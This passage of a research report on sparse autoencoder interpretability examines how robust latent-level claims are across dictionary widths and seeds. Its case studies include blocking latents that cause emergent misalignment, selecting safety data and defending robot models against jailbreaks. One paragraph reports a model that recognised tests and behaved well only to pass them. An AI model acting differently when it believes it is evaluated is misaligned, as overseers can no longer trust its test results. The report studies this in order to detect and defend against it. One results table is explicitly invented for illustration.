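If a small set of latents really is the cause, preventing fine-tuning from strengthening them should prevent emergent misalignment. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried this on Llama 3.1 8B. They selected 20 latents by a process similar to OpenAI's and added a penalty to the fine-tuning loss:

Σ max(0, zₖ − zₖ⁰)²

Here zₖ is the activation of latent *k* in the model being fine-tuned, and zₖ⁰ is its activation in the original model on the same text. The penalty applies only when a latent rises above its original level. For latents that misalignment training weakens, the two terms swap places.

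Without the penalty, fine-tuning on bad financial advice produced 40% misaligned answers on held-out prompts. A moderate penalty cut this to 21%, and a very strong one to 2.8%, though 12% of answers were then incoherent. Penalizing the same 20 latents also worked for six other kinds of fine-tuning data, where one setting cut misalignment by 93% on average with little loss of coherence. Penalizing random latents, or those that had changed most, worked less well or not at all. Ustaomeroglu and Qu got similar results on two more models, using a different SAE and newly selected latents for each.

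However, blocking more latents reduced misalignment further, so we can't treat the chosen number, 20, as a count of the causes. With longer fine-tuning, misalignment gradually returned despite the penalty.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu then looked for where the misalignment had come back. It still returned when they froze all the layers after the blocked one, so its return didn't depend on changes to those layers. It disappeared when they restored the original model's activations at the blocked layer while the model wrote its answer, which places the cause at or before that layer. A new search there found other latents that could steer the behaviour, and blocking both sets kept misalignment lower. The first 20 latents were therefore one route to misalignment among several. Showing only that they could raise and lower misalignment would not have revealed the other routes.

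### Which latents does fine-tuning change?

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) tests granularity more cleanly because it repeats an analysis on the same model at three SAE widths. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and applied SAEs with about 16,000, 65,000 and 262,000 latents to the resulting models.

Fine-tuning barely changed the direction of the raw activations, with cosine similarities of at least 0.96 between the activations before and after. The latents changed much more. After training on a sentence-inference task, the similarity of the latent activations at the widest setting was 0.874 in layer 7 and 0.557 in layer 22. Chopra found this contrast at all three widths.

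This could happen even if fine-tuning changed little. Suppose two sibling latents have decoder directions with a cosine of 0.96, and fine-tuning moves an activation from one to the other. The raw similarity is then 0.96, but the latent similarity is 0. An analyst who treated the siblings as one unit would see no change.

To identify the latents that changed, Chopra found the main directions in which fine-tuning had moved the activations. Chopra then pushed the original activations along each direction and recorded which latents switched on or off. For directions that switched unusually many latents, a language model used the labels of the ten most affected latents to sort them into categories. The table gives the share it classified as "collateral", meaning unrelated to any skill an assistant needs.

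| Task | Layer 22: 16k | Layer 22: 65k | Layer 22: 262k | Layer 7: 16k | Layer 7: 65k | Layer 7: 262k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 37% | 33% | 15% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Sentence inference | 30% | 20% | 30% | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Tool use | 43% | 26% | 12% | 70% | 30% | 40% |
| Refusing harmful requests | 40% | 20% | 10% | 27% | 23% | 20% |

In the deep layer, the share fell steadily with width on three of the four tasks. Chopra suggests that wider SAEs separate unrelated concepts better there. In the shallow layer, the share fell steadily only for refusals. These percentages come from very few latents. The sentence-inference figures are based on ten latents at each width, so relabeling one latent changes a percentage by ten points.

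Chopra also concludes that safety training is unusual because it mainly affects the shallow layer. Chopra counted 30 affected latents in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22, a pattern no other task showed. The counts were the same at every width, but the method collects ten latents for each unusual direction, so they reflect three such directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22, not a threefold difference in how many latents changed.

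The latent similarities suggest the opposite. With the widest SAEs, they were 0.898 in layer 7 and 0.707 in layer 22 after safety training, almost the same as after mathematics training (0.894 and 0.708). By this measure, both kinds of training changed layer 22 more than layer 7.

A single direction accounted for 68 to 89% of the change in layer 7 but only 17 to 33% in layer 22. Chopra notes that this holds for all three SAE widths, but the percentages could not have varied with width because they come from the raw activations, before any SAE is involved. The result is useful because it doesn't depend on a dictionary, but repeating it with three dictionaries adds no evidence.

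### Choosing safety data with a retrained SAE

Large changes in which safety latents are selected can have little effect on the final model. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* uses latents to build a set of 2,400 fine-tuning examples. It counts a latent as safety-related if it fires more often on safety data than on general text, then picks prompts that together activate as many of these latents as possible.

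The researchers repeated the process after training the SAE further on a mixture of safety and general text, keeping its width at 131,072. Thousands of latents entered or left the safety set. Some of that turnover may be superficial, because the researchers matched latents by their position in the dictionary, and a latent in the same position could have a new meaning. The decoder directions had an average cosine of only 0.73 with their directions before the further training. Still, only 914 of the 2,400 examples were the same in both runs.

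The table shows how well two models balanced safety with helpfulness after fine-tuning on each dataset. The F1 score combines avoiding unsafe answers with answering harmless requests.

| How the safety latents were chosen | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|
| By firing, original SAE | 82.3 | 87.1 |
| By firing, retrained SAE | 79.4 | 88.0 |
| By label, original SAE | 74.4 | 85.9 |

Retraining the SAE changed the overall scores by less than three points. Choosing latents by their labels changed them more, at least on Llama, mainly because the model then refused more harmless requests. Some individual tests changed more than the overall scores did. With the retrained SAE, unsafe answers on one jailbreak test fell from 26% to 18% for Qwen, and refusals on one set of harmless prompts rose from 28% to 38% for Llama.

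The conclusion that this method produces good training data is therefore fairly robust to the choice of SAE. That makes sense because the method only needs latents that together cover a wide range of risks, and many different sets could do so. The result doesn't support claims about any individual safety latent.

### Dictionary size in robot models

In *SAFE-Dict*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied the size of a dictionary used to stop vision-language-action models, which control robots, from carrying out dangerous instructions. To build the dictionary, they recorded activations on sentences about each named concept, such as "knife" or "gasoline", and took the direction of greatest variation for each, rather than training an SAE. When the estimated risk is high, the method weakens the riskiest concepts in the model's activations.

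| Concepts in dictionary | Jailbreak attacks that succeeded | Household tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 10.8% | 62.8% |
| 64 | 7.8% | 60.9% |
| 128 | 6.0% | 59.2% |
| 256 | 5.7% | 58.3% |

Without the defence, 30 to 74% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the model, and the household robot completed 66.5% of its tasks. The defence therefore worked at every size, and going beyond 128 concepts brought little benefit. (Wen and colleagues also report how often tasks were completed safely, but those rates are higher than the overall completion rates, which their definitions don't allow.)

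This sweep tests coverage, not feature splitting. The researchers estimate each concept's direction separately, so adding "scissors" doesn't change the direction for "knife". But training a wider SAE can change all the latents.

There is also some doubt about how much the individual concepts matter. On another test, giving every concept, including harmless ones, the same risk weight raised the attack success rate only from 7.8% to 8.4%, compared with about 85% without the defence, but the household robot also completed fewer tasks with equal weights. In a separate check, weakening a single concept greatly reduced unsafe actions involving it and barely affected similar harmless tasks, which is better evidence that the directions are specific.

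### Which causal claims have been tested?

The table sorts the main claims by what the researchers varied.

| Claim | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Persona latents can raise and lower emergent misalignment | Model and SAE together | Held |
| Blocking selected latents limits misalignment in short training | Model and SAE together; number of latents | Held, and more latents worked better |
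| Fine-tuning changes latents more in layer 22 than in layer 7 | SAE width | Held |
| Wider SAEs show fewer unrelated latents among those changed | SAE width | Held for three of four tasks in layer 22, one of four in layer 7 |
| Choosing data by safety latents gives a good balance of safety and helpfulness | SAE retrained at the same width | Held, with larger changes on single tests |
| Weakening risky concepts stops attacks on robot models | Number of concepts | Held |
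| The toxic persona is the strongest single cause in GPT-4o | Fine-tuning data, but not the SAE | Untested across dictionaries |
| The ten persona latents are separate causes | Nothing relevant | Untested |
| Weakening one robot concept affects only related tasks | The concept, but not the dictionary size | Untested across sizes |

The claims that held describe the effect of a whole set of latents or the model's behaviour. The Texas step in the Dallas example also held when researchers grouped the latents very differently. The untested claims are about individual latents, which are the units most likely to change with dictionary width or random seed.

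Researchers could test the persona claims directly on open-weight models. They could train SAEs of several widths and seeds on the same layer of one misaligned model and repeat the latent selection with each. If the top latents differed across SAEs but their decoder directions spanned much the same subspace, and steering within it had the same effects, the subspace would be a better candidate for the cause than any one latent.

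## How should an analyst choose a unit and report the choice?

An analyst should choose the unit that the claim requires, fix the grouping rule before seeing any results, and report how the answer changes under other reasonable choices. Researchers disagree about whether this is a sound way to work or a stopgap until someone finds better units.

### Does the task decide the unit?

Leask and colleagues suggest trying SAEs of several widths and using whichever suits the task. Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind defends a broader version of this pragmatic view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, largely trying to improve reconstruction at a given sparsity, and now thinks it learned little from this about what SAEs can do. It learned far more from proxy tasks, such as its comparison of harmful-intent detectors, where success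 can be measured and would be evidence of progress towards a safety goal.

On this view, an analyst can find out whether a unit works without first settling what the model's true features are. In the post's example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests because it had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the activations, the misalignment rate rose to about 8%, so the direction was useful whether or not it was indivisible.

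The pragmatic advice is incomplete, though. Leask and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can't determine which width a given task needs. The analyst has to try several widths, and reporting the best one will probably overstate the result.

Leask and colleagues also conclude that finding canonical units will require different methods. The case for looking for such units is strongest in an audit for unexpected behaviour, where the auditor has no task to guide the choice of unit. If another random seed would have produced different latents, the auditor would also have had different leads to follow. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh calls the reliance on proxy tasks "quietly broken" and describes the older approach as a bet that understanding will prove useful in ways nobody can specify in advance.

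One such method is ConSDL, which Choi, Lim and colleagues designed to give the same dictionary on every run (*Beyond SAEs*, 2026). ConSDL searches for the best sparse combination of directions for each activation separately, without an encoder, before it updates the dictionary. It recovered the true directions almost perfectly in 16 artificial settings, including ones where ordinary SAEs did badly. On real vision and language models, its agreement across seeds was 17.6% higher than the average of six SAE types for dictionaries, and 35.9% higher for latent activations.

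This is good evidence that some of the disagreement between seeds comes from the training method. But the artificial features occurred independently, so the test left out the parent and child features that cause absorption. A method can also give the same answer every time because of its own assumptions, so agreement alone wouldn't make the units canonical. For now, an analyst on either side of this debate has to choose a unit.

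### From the claim to the unit

The analyst should state a falsifiable claim, then identify what it is about. "Latent 4,012 fires on deceptive text" is about one latent in one SAE, so other dictionaries are irrelevant. "This monitor catches 90% of deceptive answers" is about a fixed set of latents with a fixed threshold. "The model uses a representation of deception when it lies" is about the model, so it needs a unit that would also appear in other dictionaries.

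Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give some guidance on that last kind of claim. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs, but few latents were close to that average. Many recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller, unstable group in almost none. Removing unstable latents did much less damage to the SAE's reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable latents to make up for how rarely those fire.

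The unstable latents still spanned similar subspaces in each run, which supports using a subspace as the unit when single latents don't recur. However, the subspace had an effective dimension of about 60% of the full activation space, so it is far less specific than the plane that holds the days of the week.

### Fixing the rule and repeating the test

The analyst should write down the grouping rule before measuring the outcome, including the layer, width, L0, similarity measure, clustering method, and cutoff or number of clusters. The rule should also cover latents that never fire or have no label. The analyst should form the groups on one set of text and test them on another.

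Sometimes the analyst has to look at data to set a cutoff. Leask and colleagues chose their stitching thresholds after exploratory analysis. This is reasonable as long as the final test uses data that wasn't used to choose the cutoff.

The next step is to repeat the test with other widths, seeds, similarity measures and cluster counts. A repetition is informative only if the result could have changed, and some of the percentages Chopra reported for three SAE widths could not have changed.

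To test stability across seeds, an analyst should compare runs that differ in their starting weights and, ideally, in the order of their training data. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) criticises a stability test of archetypal SAEs, which keep each decoder direction within the range of the training data. Both runs started from the same cluster centres, so their agreement could not show that the method was stable.

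The report should also say whether the researcher retrained the SAE or the network it analyzes. *PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks that solve physics equations and found that SAEs trained with different seeds had little in common, with an average cosine of about 0.35 between matched latents. Its measure of the concentration of causal effects was stable across retrained physics networks, but that is a different test from retraining the SAE.

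### Measuring agreement between groupings

Two groupings of the same latents can be compared by looking at every pair of latents and asking whether both groupings treat it the same way. The share of pairs on which they agree is the Rand index. It can be high by chance, because most pairs are in different groups in almost any fine grouping. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this:

ARI = (S − E) / ((A + B)/2 − E), where E = AB/N

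*A* is the number of pairs that share a group in one grouping, *B* is the number in the other, and *S* is the number that share a group in both. *N* is the total number of pairs, and *E* is the value of *S* expected by chance.

Two analysts might group the eight chemistry latents from the start of this report differently. One puts the four elements in one group and the other four latents in another. The other analyst makes the same split but also separates sodium and potassium from chlorine and bromine. Then A = 12, B = 8, S = 8 and N = 28, so E is about 3.4. The Rand index is 0.86, and the ARI is 0.70.

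The ARI is well below its maximum of 1 even though the second analyst only split one of the first analyst's groups. When cluster counts differ, it therefore helps to also report S/B, with *B* taken from the finer grouping. Here S/B is 1 because every pair together in the finer grouping is also together in the coarser one.

Adjusted mutual information, which Bolik and colleagues used to compare clusters of words with human categories, applies a similar correction to a different quantity:

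AMI = (I − Ī) / ((H₁ + H₂)/2 − Ī)

*I* measures, in bits, how much knowing an item's group in one grouping reduces uncertainty about its group in the other, and Ī is the amount expected by chance. H₁ and H₂ are the entropies of the two groupings, which measure how uncertain an item's group is beforehand.

Large clusters can dominate the ARI because it counts pairs. One cluster of 1,000 latents contains 499,500 pairs, while 100 clusters of ten contain 4,500 in total. AMI is less affected by this, so an analyst whose clusters vary widely in size should report both.

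Both indices compare groupings of the same items, but two SAEs have different latents. The analyst can first match latents across the SAEs and report how many had no match. SAEs trained with different seeds can share as few as 30% of their latents, so this could exclude most of the dictionary. Alternatively, the analyst can assign each passage in a fixed collection to the group of latents most active on it, then compare the two SAEs' assignments.

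### Bootstraps and baselines

A bootstrap shows whether groups depend on the text sample. The analyst draws documents at random from the sample, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the old one, then rebuilds the groups. After a few hundred repetitions, the analyst scores each pair of latents by the share of runs that put the two in the same group. Drawing whole documents is better than drawing tokens, because tokens from one document are not independent. A bootstrap over text can't test groups based on decoder cosine, because the decoder directions stay the same whatever the text. Testing those groups requires retraining the autoencoder with new random seeds.

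Shuffling each latent's activations, as in the test for hierarchy, shows what the clustering method finds when the latents are unrelated. To test what a group does, an analyst needs to compare it with random groups that have the same number of latents and similar firing frequencies. If the frequencies differ, a group could seem important only because its latents fire often.

A stricter baseline replaces the dictionary with one whose directions have barely moved from their random starting points. Such SAEs can do well on standard evaluations. Korznikov and colleagues trained some that scored 0.73 for causal editing, compared with 0.72 for ordinary SAEs. If a claim about a group holds just as well in one of these SAEs, the learned directions probably aren't the reason.

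### One claim in 27 combinations

Suppose an analyst claims that removing a model's deception latents makes it deceive less often. The analyst trains SAEs at three widths with three seeds each and defines the unit in three ways: the single latent that best separates deceptive from honest text, that latent plus its neighbours by decoder cosine similarity, and that latent plus those that often fire in the same passages.

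The table gives invented results for new prompts. Each number is the drop in the rate of deceptive answers, in percentage points, minus the average drop from removing matched random sets. Each cell has three numbers, one for each seed.

| Unit | 16,000 latents | 65,000 latents | 262,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single latent | 14, 11, 12 | 9, 3, 6 | 2, −1, 4 |
| Decoder-cosine group | 15, 12, 13 | 13, 10, 12 | 11, 8, 10 |
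| Co-firing group | 13, 12, 10 | 12, 9, 11 | 19, 5, 7 |

Reporting only the best result, a fall of 19 points, would be accurate but very misleading, because the same unit at the same width gave falls of 5 and 7 points with the other seeds. The median of all 27 results is 11 points, the middle half lie between 7 and 12, and the full range is −1 to 19.

Suppose also that 95% of the random sets are within 4 points of their average. All 18 results for groups are outside that range, but only five of the nine results for single latents are. The analyst could fairly report: "Removing a group of deception latents reduced deceptive answers by 5 to 19 points more than removing random latents did, at every width and seed. Removing a single latent worked reliably only in the narrowest SAEs."

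A specification curve is a standard way to present such results in social science. *Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020) proposes running every reasonable version of an analysis and showing all the results together. The upper panel of the figure shows the estimates sorted from smallest to largest, and a grid below it marks the choices behind each one (Method Atlas, *Specification Curve*). In this example, the grid would show that the four lowest results all used a single latent, and that three of them came from the widest SAEs.

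FORRT's *Specification Curve Analysis* distinguishes the method from the related multiverse analysis partly by its use of statistical inference. For the deception example, the analyst could shuffle which passages count as deceptive, select the latents again and rerun all 27 tests. Repeating this several hundred times would show how often a median of 11 arises by chance.

The 27 results come from nine SAEs and a single language model, so they aren't independent, and "23 of 27 succeeded" shouldn't go into a test that assumes they are. An analyst could also hide a weak result among many near-copies of a strong one. For example, using three cluster counts or cutoffs for each type of group would raise the number of group results from 18 to 54 without any new SAEs. The list of combinations therefore belongs in the plan written beforehand.

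### What benchmarks measure across widths

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), the most widely used SAE benchmark, evaluated more than 200 SAEs on eight measures, most of them at widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Some measures cover reconstruction, automatic labels, absorption, and how well a few latents can detect a concept. Others test interventions, such as changing the country the model gives for Paris without changing the language it gives for Parisians.

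Reconstruction and label scores generally improved with width. Absorption got worse for every type of SAE, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. Most types also got worse at spurious correlation removal (SCR), which tests whether deleting a few latents can rid a classifier of a bias, such as a link between gender and profession.

The SCR trend is now doubtful. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* gave the test an artificial SAE that was perfect by construction, and 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored higher. It recommends against using SCR or the related targeted probe perturbation. It also compared four similar Matryoshka variants with three training seeds each, and only seven of 34 scores separated the variants with confidence. On several others, a different variant scored best for each seed. An analyst who picks a width by its benchmark score should therefore check that the ranking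 holds across seeds.

SAEBench does evaluate latents in sets, using up to five to detect a concept and up to 500 to remove one. But it chooses each set using labelled examples of the concept, so its scores don't show whether an analyst's own clusters are coherent, recur with another seed, or correspond to clusters at another width.

SynthSAEBench could help fill this gap. It has 16,384 artificial features, of which 10,880 belong to 128 separate trees, so the true families are known. Its two main scores match latents to features one at a time, but an analyst could also cluster the latents and use the ARI to compare the clusters with the trees.

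### Costs, and what to do with one public SAE

Training takes most of the time in a sweep. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 or 131,072 latents, and each took about 12 hours on one A100, a data-centre GPU. At that rate, the nine SAEs in the example would take 108 hours. Running SAEBench on all nine would add about 19 hours on a cheaper GPU, going by Karvonen and colleagues' timings for SAEs with 16,000 latents. Regrouping the latents takes little time by comparison. Public collections often include several widths but rarely several seeds, so an analyst with limited compute should usually use it to train SAEs with different seeds.

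Many models have only one public SAE, and the analyst may be unable to train another. The analyst can still vary the grouping, the text sample and the labels. A probe trained on the raw activations can also test the claim without an SAE.

The SAE itself can also help predict which latents would recur. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) predicts this from six statistics of a single training run. On Pythia 70M, its classifier ranked a stable latent above an unstable one 87% of the time. The best single predictor, a latent's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary, did so 82% of the time. Latents in crowded regions were more stable, which surprised the researchers. Members of a tight decoder cluster may therefore be safer units than isolated latents.

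A classifier trained on Pythia scored 77% on GPT-2 small after the researchers rescaled the statistics for the new model. Without rescaling, it scored 41%, which is worse than guessing. They tested only TopK SAEs on small models, so the method may not work for the JumpReLU SAEs that Google has released for Gemma.

Labels are a rougher guide to stability. Gerasimov and colleagues found the word "substring" in 38.9% of the labels for unstable latents and 11.3% of those for stable ones. A latent that seems to detect a word fragment is therefore a riskier basis for a claim than one that detects a phrase or a broader meaning.

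None of these checks can replace a second dictionary. An analyst who has only one should name it in the claim, as in "in this SAE, with 65,000 latents at layer 12, removing these 14 latents reduced deceptive answers by 11 points".
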